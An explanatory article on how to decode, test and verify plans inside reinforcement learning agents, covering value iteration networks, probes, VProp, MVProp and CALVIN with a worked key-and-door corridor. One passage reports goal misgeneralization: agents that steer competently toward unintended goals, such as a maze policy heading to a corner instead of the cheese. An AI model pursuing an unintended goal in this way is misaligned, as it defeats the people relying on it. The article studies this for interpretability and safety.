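# Reading and checking hierarchical plans in reinforcement learning agents: value iteration networks, options and task networks

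## What a hierarchical plan is, and what reading and checking one involve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Some agents trained this way work out a course of action and then follow it, rather than only responding to their immediate situation. A hierarchical plan is a course of action with more than one level. The upper level specifies broad steps, such as getting a key before trying a door, and the lower level specifies the individual moves within each step.

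Reading a plan means using the agent's internals to describe the actions or subgoals it is going to pursue. Checking a plan means establishing that the plan, or the resulting behaviour, meets a stated requirement. Both are difficult because most trained agents are neural networks, so whatever plan they have consists of numbers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives a practical reason for trying. A person can follow and correct a robot whose decisions look like "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", but can understand very little from the forces at its joints. The survey adds that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour a person can interpret.

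### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ afterwards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the road that led there makes no difference. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on:

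$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

A reward on the first move counts in full, and each move of delay after that multiplies its value by $\gamma$, so the same reward is worth less the later it comes.

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from $s$. When the rewards and transitions are known, an algorithm called value iteration finds it. The algorithm starts from some guess $V_0$ for every state, commonly zero, and then repeats one update:

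$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a), \qquad Q_n(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma V_n(s')\bigr]$$

Here $Q_n(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then receiving the current estimate of the next state's value. The update sets the value of $s$ to the highest $Q_n(s,a)$ over all actions. A sweep updates every state once, and the values converge to $V^*$ with repeated sweeps. The optimal policy then takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

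Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Value Iteration Networks* that the values of all the states together encode everything about the optimal plan, although this procedure never lists the moves. Anyone who has the values, rewards and transitions can write the moves down by stepping from state to state and taking the best action in each.

### A corridor with a key and a door

One small problem can illustrate all the kinds of plan that follow. A corridor has seven cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at a time.

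| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | | agent | | door | | goal |

The agent picks up the key on entering cell 1. The door in cell 5 opens only if the agent has the key. Entering cell 7 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

For this to be an MDP, the state must record both the agent's cell and whether it has the key. Cell 4 with the key and cell 4 without it are different states, because the agent can move right from there only if it has the key. The best route takes eight moves, two left to the key and then six right to the goal. The reward arrives on the eighth move and is discounted seven times, so the starting state has a value of $0.9^7 = 0.478$.

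### Plans and reactive policies

An agent that walks left, fetches the key and comes back may not have planned anything. Tamar and colleagues call a policy network "reactive" if it maps an observation to an action without any explicit planning computation. Such a network can still appear to plan ahead, because training favours actions that had good long-term consequences in the situations it covered. They grant that a reactive policy could learn the optimal policy for every possible layout if the training data covered them all. But reactive policies can do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary convolutional networks learned a set of training maps easily but generalised poorly to new ones.

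In the corridor, a reactive network might have learned only to go left when it is in cell 3 without the key. A single successful run would look exactly like a planner's, but if the key were in cell 4 instead, the network would still go left.

A definition of planning therefore has to refer to what happens inside the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines plans as sequences of potential future actions. Under its definition, an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Reinforcement learning researchers had usually also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond. Bush and colleagues studied a puzzle-playing agent with no such component, and they require only that the agent predict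 consequences in some way. Their definition is otherwise close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have described it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

The definition covers decision-time planning, the computation an agent does while choosing its next action. It excludes background planning, in which the agent uses a world model during training to improve its policy. The resulting policy can be purely reactive when it acts, in which case there is no plan to read.

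A future can be predictable without being planned, because planning also involves evaluation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many of its future outputs from its internals, yet the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two causal conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and the same representation must cause the model to produce a lead-up into which the word fits. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, for instance, internal features for "accountant" push the model to write "an" where it would otherwise tend to write "a".

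Applied to the corridor, Hanna and Ameisen's standard would require that a representation of the goal in cell 7 help cause the agent to go left. This is a strict test of working backwards from a goal, but it does not test whether the agent compared routes. For agents whose mistakes have consequences in an environment, the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require seems more useful to look for.

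An agent can also plan at some moments and react at others. *When to Plan* (2026) studies agents with a learned rule for choosing between the two. It reports that in three of five tasks the rule came to choose each nearly equally often, while on a robot-arm task it chose reactive control more than 75% of the time. The paper's interpretation is that the arm's reactive policy partly carried over to unfamiliar tasks but could not complete them without planning. Finding a plan in such an agent at one step is weak evidence that there will be one at the next.

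### Two senses of hierarchy

A plan can be hierarchical in space or in time, and the two are easy to confuse because both put one level of planning on top of another.

In a spatial hierarchy, the upper level does the same job as the lower one at a lower resolution. To speed up planning, Tamar and colleagues built a hierarchical version of their network that first runs value iteration on a shrunken copy of the map, then passes the coarse values to a second round on the full map. Information about the goal needs at least one sweep for every step of distance, so on a map shrunk by a factor of $d$ it travels $d$ times as fast, with some loss of accuracy.

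In the temporal sense, a hierarchy divides tasks into subtasks. The upper level chooses a subtask, the lower level works on it for a stretch of time, and then the upper level chooses again. Klissarov and colleagues compare subtasks to functions in a programming language, which a programmer can reuse without looking inside and combine into larger programs. Hundreds of single steps may result from a handful of upper-level decisions.

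In the corridor, a coarse map might merge cell 1 with cell 2 and cell 3 with cell 4, and assign each block a value. A division into subtasks might be to fetch the key, pass the door and walk to the goal. Cell 3 always belongs to the same block on the coarse map, but its subtask changes from "fetch the key" at the start to "pass the door" when the agent comes back through. A reader can compare a requirement about order, such as having the key before trying the door, directly with a list of subtasks. With a coarse value map, the reader would first have to trace the route from block to block.

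Sometimes the levels in a network's name have neither meaning. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a 27-million-parameter network for grid puzzles, with a "low-level" internal state that changes several times per cycle and a "high-level" state that changes once. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that the high-level state carried the developing solution in Sudoku, but that in mazes the low-level state carried the half-finished path more strongly, so the names would have been a poor guide to where to look for the route.

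### Three questions to ask of a plan

Someone who has a trained agent and wants to rely on its plan has three things to find out, in this order:

1. Can an observer decode a plan from the agent?
2. Does the agent act on what the observer decoded?
3. Does the plan meet the requirement?

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen concept from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A linear probe takes a vector of activations $z$ and computes $w^{\top}z + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In the corridor, a probe might predict from the activations in cell 3 whether the agent will visit cell 1 before cell 5. One reason to keep probes simple is the common view, recorded in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex one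 may infer features the network does not use. According to another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a poor score may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models that take in images and language, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A concept is weakly decodable if the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after someone changes the input so that the correct answer changes. In the corridor, if the key lay in cell 1 in every training episode, a probe that always answered "cell 1 first" would score perfectly while extracting nothing. If the key were moved to cell 4, where a competent agent turns right, the probe would have to change its answer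 to be correct.

An agent may not use a piece of information even if an observer can decode it accurately from the agent's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To find out whether the agent uses the information, an observer has to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

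Rodrigues and Kang did this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Linear probes could tell whether there was a valid path from start to goal with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level one. The researchers then removed from the activations everything that lay along a probe's direction. With $\hat{w}$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, the operation is

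$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Removing the direction that the probes had found changed behaviour very little, about as much as removing directions chosen at random. Wiping the whole high-level state at every step, however, lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points. So the network depended on the state, but the direction the probes could read had no special role. This evidence is limited because the network learned from solved puzzles rather than from reward, and because removing one direction could miss information that the network stores in several places at once. Even with these limits, decoding information from the state does not show that the network acts on it.

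An agent may also act on exactly what an observer decoded and still do the wrong thing. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the top-right corner region of the maze. The researchers located internal representations of the network's goals and steered its movements by changing them. When the cheese was elsewhere, though, the network sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. The researchers had found goals rather than a full route, but in either case, knowing where an agent is heading and being able to redirect it do not make the destination correct.

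This failure is called goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions. Evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal does not reveal whether it is the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a formal test for goal-directed behaviour classed two policies as agents, one that succeeded and one that went to the wrong place after the goal had moved. Better planning may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts an experiment in which an agent trained with more boxes than keys went on collecting keys when they outnumbered boxes, although most of the keys then had no use. The paper argues that if the reward model an agent plans with is biased, a more accurate model of transitions can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. An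 agent that favoured keys in this way would start the corridor with the same two moves as an agent that was after the goal. Testing them in a version with the door already open might distinguish them.

A plan can also fall short because the agent has not finished making it. Bush and colleagues' agent solves none of 200 specially built puzzle levels when it has to move immediately, but it solves the vast majority when it can first stand still for some extra steps.

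### Where the reading starts

How much work each question takes depends on how the designers built the agent. Decoding is hardest when they provided no planning structure. The observer then has to guess which concepts the agent might plan with, train a probe for each, and intervene on whatever the probes find. If the observer guesses wrong, the results may look the same as if the agent had no plan.

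A hierarchical task network (HTN), at the other extreme, is a written breakdown of large tasks into smaller ones and finally into actions. A person can read "fetch the key, pass the door, walk to the goal" without a probe. But the learned skills that carry out these steps may not do what their labels say; for example, the one labelled "fetch the key" may not fetch it.

An agent that works with options, which are reusable skills with their own conditions for starting and stopping, falls somewhere between. Its upper level outputs an identifier for the chosen option, so an observer can see when the agent switches from one skill to another. The identifier may be a goal that a person can recognise, or just a number. Klissarov and colleagues note that some discovery methods only make sure that different identifiers go with distinguishable behaviour, so an observer can tell that option 4 differs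 from option 5 but not what either is for.

A value iteration network (VIN) has a planning module in a known place, with a grid of learned rewards and a grid of computed values that an observer can lay over the map cell by cell. These grids can still be a poor guide to the real task, because the network plans on an internal MDP that it learned, whose rewards and transitions need not match the real ones. They can also be a poor guide to the agent's action, because the module passes its values to a reactive policy, which makes the final choice.

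## Reading the plan in a value iteration network

Tamar and colleagues introduced the value iteration network in 2016 by building the value iteration algorithm out of ordinary neural network layers. The network runs this fixed algorithm on an internal MDP, called the latent MDP. The designers choose the latent states, which in a grid world means one for each cell of the map. Training on examples adjusts the latent rewards and transitions until the network outputs the right moves.

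### From the observation to a move

In the grid-world experiments, each map has randomly placed obstacles and one goal cell, and the agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The network receives the agent's position and an image of the map made of two grids, one with a 1 in every obstacle cell and the other with a 1 in the goal cell.

A small convolutional network, $f_R$, converts this image into the reward map $\bar R$, which has one number per cell. A convolutional layer computes each output cell from a small window of the input around that cell, using the same weights, called the kernel, for every window.

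The planning module, or VI module, then starts from a value map $\bar V$ of zeros and begins its sweeps. In each sweep it computes a grid of $\bar Q$ values for every action channel $\bar a$. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018), which describes a later relative of the VIN, writes this step with separate kernels for rewards, $W^R$, and for values, $W^V$. With $(u,v)$ running over the nine positions of a 3×3 window, the update is

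$$\bar Q_{\bar a}(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} \Bigl[ W^R_{\bar a}(u,v)\,\bar R(i+u,j+v) + W^V_{\bar a}(u,v)\,\bar V(i+u,j+v) \Bigr]$$

The weights in $W^V$ take the place of the discounted transition probabilities in exact value iteration, so the convolution can compute an expected next value. Tamar and colleagues initialised such kernels by hand for a task with continuous movement. The kernel for a north-west move had $\gamma$ in its top left corner and 0 elsewhere, so it multiplied the value of the north-western neighbour by $\gamma$. Training doesn't constrain these weights, so they may become negative or stop summing to $\gamma$.

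The module completes the sweep by taking the highest channel in each cell:

$$\bar V(i,j) = \max_{\bar a} \bar Q_{\bar a}(i,j)$$

The network repeats both steps $K$ times with the same kernels. Tamar and colleagues set $K$ to 10 for maps of 8×8 cells, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28, so that information about the goal could reach every cell.

Of all the numbers the module has computed, the network now keeps only the $\bar Q$ values at the agent's own position, $\psi(s) = \bar Q(s,\cdot)$. The final layer multiplies them by learned weights $w_a$ and turns the results into a probability for each move:

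$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(w_a^{\top}\psi(s))}{\sum_b \exp(w_b^{\top}\psi(s))}$$

The training set consisted of 5,000 random maps with seven shortest routes on each. For each cell along a route, the network had to output the move an optimal planner would make. The training algorithm passed the errors back through all the sweeps to the kernels and $f_R$.

### Following the plan from cell to cell

To read the plan for a given observation, an observer can proceed as follows:

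1. Plot the reward map and see whether the goal stands out as high and the obstacles as low.
2. Plot the value map after the last sweep.
3. Start in the agent's cell, find the action with the highest $\bar Q$, step to the cell it leads to, and repeat.
4. Run the agent from the same cell and compare its moves with this route.

The corridor gives a small example if the agent already has the key. Exact value iteration then produces these values:

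| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

Cell 6 is worth 1 because the next move collects the reward, and each cell further left is worth 0.9 times its right-hand neighbour. Cell 7 is worth 0 because the episode ends there. An observer who stepped to the neighbour with the highest value would therefore turn back at cell 6. The third step of the procedure avoids this by comparing the values of actions, which include the reward each one collects. In cell 6, moving right is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ and moving left is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

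Even a VIN that always moves correctly may well produce different numbers from these. Its kernels are the same in every cell, including the goal, so they cannot make the latent episode end at the goal. Suppose the latent MDP gives a reward of 1 for entering cell 7 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The best latent plan is to step on and off the goal forever, and with enough sweeps the value of cell 6 approaches $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 5.26. Moving right is still the best action in cells 1 to 6.

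The scale of the reward map is also arbitrary. Multiplying the map by ten multiplies every $\bar Q$ by ten, and dividing the final weights by ten then gives exactly the same move probabilities. An observer can compare one cell's value with another's but should not take a cell's value as the reward the agent expects to collect.

The third step also assumes that the observer knows which direction each action channel stands for. Tamar and colleagues gave the grid-world network ten channels for eight moves, and the channels have no labels. Swapping two channels, along with their weights in the final layer, would not change the agent's behaviour. The observer can try to infer a channel's direction from its kernel. For example, a channel whose $W^V$ has one large weight in the top left corner probably stands for north-west. But the final layer can combine several channels into one move, so the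 channel with the highest value may not determine which move the agent makes.

It is safer to use the final layer to translate the $\bar Q$ values into moves. One run of the sweeps produces these values for every cell on the map, including those the agent has not visited. The observer can apply the final layer to each cell and draw an arrow for the most probable move. If the map does not change and the agent always takes its most probable move, the arrows show the route it will attempt. The value map can help explain the arrows. If an arrow points away from the direction that the kernels and values suggest, the observer has either misread a channel or found a place where the final layer does something other than pick the best action.

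In the grid-world network, the final layer receives only $\psi(s)$, so the agent's actions must depend on the planning module's output. The architecture therefore partly answers, without an experiment, the question of whether the agent acts on what an observer decoded. This does not extend to every VIN, because the general design also allows the final policy to use the observation.

Tamar and colleagues built a value iteration network for finding Wikipedia pages by following links. It added scores from a planner, which worked on a small part of the website, to scores from a reactive network. Starting from the root page, the combined network succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a reactive network alone on 1,025. Starting from random pages, they succeeded on 346 and 304 of 4,000 queries, respectively. Reading the planner's values would probably explain little about the successes from the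 root page, since a reactive network succeeded almost as often without a planner.

### Obstacles in the reward map

In the real grid world, an obstacle blocks transitions, so the agent cannot enter that cell. A VIN cannot represent obstacles this way because its kernels apply the same moves everywhere. Its latent MDP therefore allows moves into walls, and the network can only discourage them by giving wall cells a low reward.

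The longer the way round a wall, the lower the wall's reward must be to keep the plan from crossing it. Suppose a wall cell lies between the agent and the goal, entering the wall gives a reward of $-0.5$, and entering the goal gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, going through the wall takes two moves and is worth $-0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4$. A detour of $n$ moves is worth $0.9^{n-1}$, so a nine-move detour (0.43) is better than going through the wall, but a ten-move detour (0.39) is worse. Small training maps might never include a detour long enough to expose the problem. The reward map would look right, with a dark cell for each wall, even when the plan ran through one of them.

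The value map can be misleading in the same place. In this example, the agent receives the penalty when it enters the wall. An agent already inside the wall would be one move from the goal, so the wall cell has a value of 1 and would be one of the brightest cells on a plot.

In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) measured how often this weakness occurs. They trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked whether, in each cell, it scored every permitted move above every move into a wall. In 24.6% of cells it did not, so someone reading the plan cannot rely on the scores there to tell permitted moves from blocked ones. They call this an unacceptable risk of collision for a robot, although the figure is not a collision rate, because the agent makes only its top-scoring move, which may still be permitted. They also found false peaks in the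 value map, where a cell other than the goal had a higher value than all its neighbours and the agent stopped moving.

They point out that the network also differs from true value iteration because rewards and values pass through different kernels, so neither kernel has to be a table of transition probabilities. One channel could take its reward from the cell to the north and its value from the cell to the south, which no real move does. A reward map displaced by one cell could work as well as a correct one if $W^R$ were displaced the other way. If the bright spot on the reward map lies beside the goal, the observer should check the kernels before concluding that the agent is heading for the wrong cell.

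### The evidence that VINs learned to plan

The direct evidence in the original paper comes from plots of the learned reward and values for one sample map. The reward was strongly negative at the obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The values were highest at the goal and rose towards it around the obstacles. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the module had learned a useful planning computation, which seems reasonable for that map. But they did not test this by changing the reward map. An observer could raise the reward of another cell, run the sweeps again and see whether the agent goes there. Lowering the reward of a cell on the agent's route would test whether it takes the next best route.

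The rest of the evidence is about behaviour on new maps. Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and a fully convolutional network (FCN), whose first layer looks at the whole map at once. These are the shares of test routes from 2016 that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle:

| Map size | VIN | CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
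| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network chose the wrong move slightly less often than the VIN (an error of 0.09 against 0.11) but completed far fewer routes. Tamar and colleagues think the VIN's errors fell on less important parts of the route. An observer who compares a decoded plan with the agent's behaviour should likewise compare whole routes, because a high rate of agreement on single moves can hide the one mistake that keeps the agent from the goal.

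All these networks learned from an optimal planner's routes. In a separate experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained a VIN by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. They began with goals close to the agent and gradually moved them further away. On 16×16 test maps, the VIN reached the goal 82.5% of the time and the CNN 33.1%, although the CNN had twice as many training iterations. On 8×8 maps, the difference was much smaller, 90.9% against 86.9%. The planning structure still gave the VIN an advantage without a planner to copy, but the VIN performed worse than when it had one.

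Another experiment gave each sweep its own weights instead of using the same kernels throughout. Success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with only a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. Sharing kernels therefore helps the network learn. It is also the reason for treating the layers as repeated updates of a single latent MDP, since layers with separate weights could each compute something different. But the networks without shared kernels still succeeded on most maps, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a network is performing value iteration.

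The hardest test of the reward map used photographs of Mars. Tamar and colleagues divided each 128×128-pixel image into a 16×16 grid and counted a cell as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network received the image and the goal, but no elevation data or obstacle labels. It succeeded on 84.8% of routes. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the true obstacle labels and gave its output to an exact planner, which succeeded on 90.3%.

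In this network, $f_R$ has to estimate from the image which ground is too steep. An observer could overlay the reward map on the elevation data to see where the estimate is wrong. This would show whether the network failed because it missed a slope or because it planned a route across a slope despite giving it a low reward. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Transitions that differ from cell to cell

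Two later designs give the planner a way to represent a wall as a wall. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, replaced the shared kernels with a number $p_c$ for each cell $c$, which controls how much value can pass through it. When $p_c$ is near 1, value from neighbouring cells passes through, and when it is near 0 the cell is blocked. Their network, VProp, also learns a reward $r^{\text{in}}$ for entering each cell and a cost $r^{\text{out}}$ for leaving it. In every sweep, a cell keeps its old value or takes a better one from a neighbour $c'$:

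$$v_c \leftarrow \max\Bigl(v_c,\ \max_{c'}\bigl[p_c\,v_{c'} + r^{\text{in}}_{c'} - r^{\text{out}}_c\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The agent then moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, so an observer who follows the highest values is applying the agent's own rule and has no unlabelled channels to interpret. This holds only when each action leads to a known neighbouring cell. When it isn't known which cell each action leads to, Nardelli and colleagues suggest learning a function from the neighbouring values to an action, which again leaves the observer a final layer to interpret.

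VProp still has two ways to represent an obstacle, a low $p_c$ or a high cost of leaving the cell. Nardelli and colleagues found that this made it harder to move to larger maps, because a cost that is high enough for the detours on a small map may be too low on a large one. It also means that an observer has to consult both maps to know whether a cell is closed. Their second design, MVProp, removes the costs and propagates only positive rewards:

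$$v_c \leftarrow \max\Bigl(v_c,\ \max_{c'}\bigl[r_c + p_c\,(v_{c'} - r_c)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

A low $p_c$ is now the only way to block a route, so the observer knows which map to check for walls.

When trained by reinforcement learning, MVProp reached the goal on all 64×64 test maps, VProp on 53.2% and the VIN on 4.0%. On 16×16 maps from the original VIN data, the VIN reached the goal on 63.6%, less than the 82.5% Tamar and colleagues had reported in their own reinforcement learning experiment. MVProp's design should make its maps easier to read, but the experiments measured rewards, success and path length, and did not test whether the learned $p_c$ matched the real walls.

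The network that Ishida and Henriques proposed, CALVIN (Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network), separates two things that a transition model usually combines. A motion model $\hat P(s'-s|a)$ describes where an action leads when it works, and is the same in every cell. A second prediction, $\hat A(s,a)$, lies between 0 and 1 and expresses whether the action is available in that cell at all. For every action except "done", which ends the task, the update is

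$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat A(s,a)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'-s|a)\,V(s')$$

If $\hat A(s,a)$ is 0, no value comes back from the other side of the wall, however good the cells there are. The reward term changes as well, so that an unavailable action earns a learned penalty $\hat R_F$:

$$R(s,a) = \hat R_F\,(1-\hat A(s,a)) + \hat A(s,a)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'-s|a)\,\hat R(a,s'-s)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, so each channel has a fixed meaning. The VIN in the same comparison had 40 hidden action channels, far more than the number of available moves.

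In 1.6% of cells, CALVIN scored at least one collision as high as or higher than a permitted move, compared with 24.6% for the VIN. In fully visible 15×15 mazes, CALVIN reached the goal in 99.0% of trials, and the VIN in 75.6%, with wide variation between training runs. The network from *Gated Path Planning Networks*, which replaces the maximum over actions with a more flexible learned component, reached 91.3%. Ishida and Henriques found this network's values hard to interpret and note that it has no explicit reward map, so a planner that succeeds more often than the VIN can be harder to read.

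*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a fuller account of CALVIN, describes CALVIN's values and rewards as "fully interpretable". The equations and sample plots support much of this claim, since each quantity has a defined role and walls have low values in the plots. By contrast, Ishida and Henriques write that the VIN's reward map "does not offer a direct interpretation" when the agent can also turn, because all actions and orientations share it. In the run they plotted, some of the higher values lay inside obstacles, and the agent ended up alternating between two orientations.

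The availability map still needs care, because CALVIN has to learn which moves are legal from the moves in the example routes. It treats an action as unavailable when the predicted chance of choosing it falls below a learned threshold, so it could mark a legal move as unavailable if the expert never makes it. In the corridor, an expert starting from cell 3 without the key always goes left. The network might learn that moving right from there is unavailable, although the agent could walk to cell 4. A reader of the map would then wrongly conclude that the corridor is blocked there.

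Bright areas on CALVIN's value map may also be unexplored cells rather than the goal. When the agent can see only two cells ahead and has to explore, the network gives all unexplored cells high values, then changes those values once the target comes into view. The network replans at every step, so an early map shows where the agent will look next. To save sweeps, Ishida and Henriques also start each new plan from the previous step's values, so an observer who recomputes the map from zeros may get a somewhat different map from the one the agent used.

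CALVIN's advantage was less certain on photographs from a real robot. In the rooms used for training, CALVIN found the target object in 70.3% of trials and the VIN found it in 61.6%, but in new rooms the figures were 47.6% and 45.0%. The clear maps from the mazes are weak evidence about what an observer would find with real photographs.

### The corridor before the agent has the key

From cell 3, the agent should go left if it doesn't have the key and right if it does. A value map over positions has only one number per cell, so it gives the same direction from cell 3 in both cases.

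The map could have a second layer, so that every cell has one value without the key and another with it. Exact value iteration gives:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | – | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 | – | – |
| With the key | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The dashes mark combinations that cannot occur. Without the key, the values rise to the left. Moving left from cell 2 takes the agent to cell 1 and into the lower row, where the value is 0.59, and discounting this gives the 0.53 in cell 2. Before the agent moves, an observer can read the whole plan by following the upper row to the key, changing rows, and following the lower row to the goal.

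Ishida and Henriques already plan on layered maps, with one layer for each of eight directions the robot can face. A layer for the key would be harder to add to a VIN, because the change from the upper row to the lower one happens only in cell 1, and a kernel that is the same in every cell must allow the change everywhere or nowhere. If the kernel allows it everywhere, the latent agent can obtain a key in cell 4. Penalizing the agent for being in cell 4 with the key does not cleanly solve this. A VIN attaches rewards to states, not to moves between them, so the penalty would also fall on an agent that had fetched the key from cell 1 and was on its way back. CALVIN could represent the change if picking up the key were a separate action, available only in cell 1.

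Alternatively, the network can keep a single layer and let $f_R$ move the target, provided the observation includes whether the agent has the key. Before the pickup, the reward map peaks at cell 1, and cells 2, 3 and 4 are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. After the pickup, the peak is at cell 7 and the values are those of the lower row. Both maps are easy to read and lead to the right moves, but the first contains nothing about the door or the goal, so an observer at the start would learn only that the agent is going to cell 1. The order of the two targets depends on $f_R$, an ordinary convolutional network that does no planning.

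MVProp would show more of why the agent turns left. Suppose the key and the goal each have a reward of 1, open cells have $p_c = 0.9$, and the closed door has $p_c = 0$. The values from cell 1 to cell 7 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0, 0.9 and 1. The goal's value stops at the door, so an observer can see that the agent turns left because the way right is closed. The map doesn't show that fetching the key will open the door.

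An observer who knows how the corridor works can obtain the second map early by giving the network the observation it would receive after the pickup, with the agent in cell 1, and plotting the maps again. Joining the two plots gives the complete route of eight moves. But the observer supplied the connection between them, so the result is a prediction of what the agent will do in each situation, not evidence that the agent had planned the second part when it set out for the key.

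## Reading longer plans: coarse maps and deeper networks

Each sweep of a value iteration network carries information only one cell further, so a goal $L$ steps away cannot affect the agent's choice until the planning module has run at least $L$ sweeps. In the corridor, once the agent has the key, the first sweep gives a value above zero only to cell 6, the second adds cell 5, and the fourth reaches cell 3. After three sweeps, moving left and moving right from cell 3 are both worth zero. Before the agent has the key, the reward is eight moves away, so a planner on the two-layer map needs eight sweeps to give moving left a value above zero.

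A network with too few sweeps still outputs a move, and the move may be right. But its value map contains no route from the agent to the goal that an observer could follow.

Designers can shorten the distance by planning on a coarser map, or they can add sweeps. With a coarser map, the observer has to reconcile two maps. Extra sweeps keep everything on one map but make the network deeper, and very deep networks are hard to train. Options also shorten the distance, because a single update can cover a whole skill.

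### A coarse map above a fine one

In the hierarchical VIN, Tamar and colleagues halve the map in each direction for the coarse round of value iteration. They then enlarge the coarse values to the original size and feed them to the fine planning module, next to the reward map. If $\bar U$ stands for the enlarged coarse values and $W^U$ for their kernel, the fine module's update becomes

$$\bar Q_{\bar a}(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} \Bigl[ W^R_{\bar a}(u,v)\,\bar R(i+u,j+v) + W^U_{\bar a}(u,v)\,\bar U(i+u,j+v) + W^V_{\bar a}(u,v)\,\bar V(i+u,j+v) \Bigr]$$

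With this change, $K$ could fall from 36 to 16 on 28×28 maps, while success rose from 97% to 98.1%. Successful routes were also closer to the shortest possible. On the two smaller map sizes, where the ordinary VIN succeeded more than 99% of the time, the hierarchical VIN did very slightly worse. Sixteen fine sweeps cannot carry information across a 28×28 map, so on the longest routes the agent's first moves must have depended on the coarse values.

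Tamar and colleagues describe the upper level's output as reward shaping, extra reward that guides a planner towards good regions before the real reward has reached it. Suppose the coarse map of the corridor merges cells 1 and 2, cells 3 and 4, and cells 5 and 6, and leaves cell 7 on its own. With the key in hand, the coarse values rise from left to right. The planner then needs only one fine sweep to favour moving right from cell 3, because moving left would enter a block with a lower value.

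The coarse module produces a number for every block, including those far from the route. The network never selects a block as a subgoal, commits the agent to entering a particular block next, or registers that it has arrived, so the blocks along this route are not a list of subgoals. The weights in $W^U$ are learned too, so the coarse values may have little influence on the fine module. An observer can test this by raising the coarse value of one block, repeating only the fine sweeps, and seeing whether the route bends towards that block.

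The fine value map also becomes harder to interpret. Every sweep uses the coarse values in the same way as a reward, so a latent agent can collect them repeatedly by staying in a block with a high coarse value. A peak on the fine map may therefore mark such a block rather than the goal.

### Planning on a simplified world

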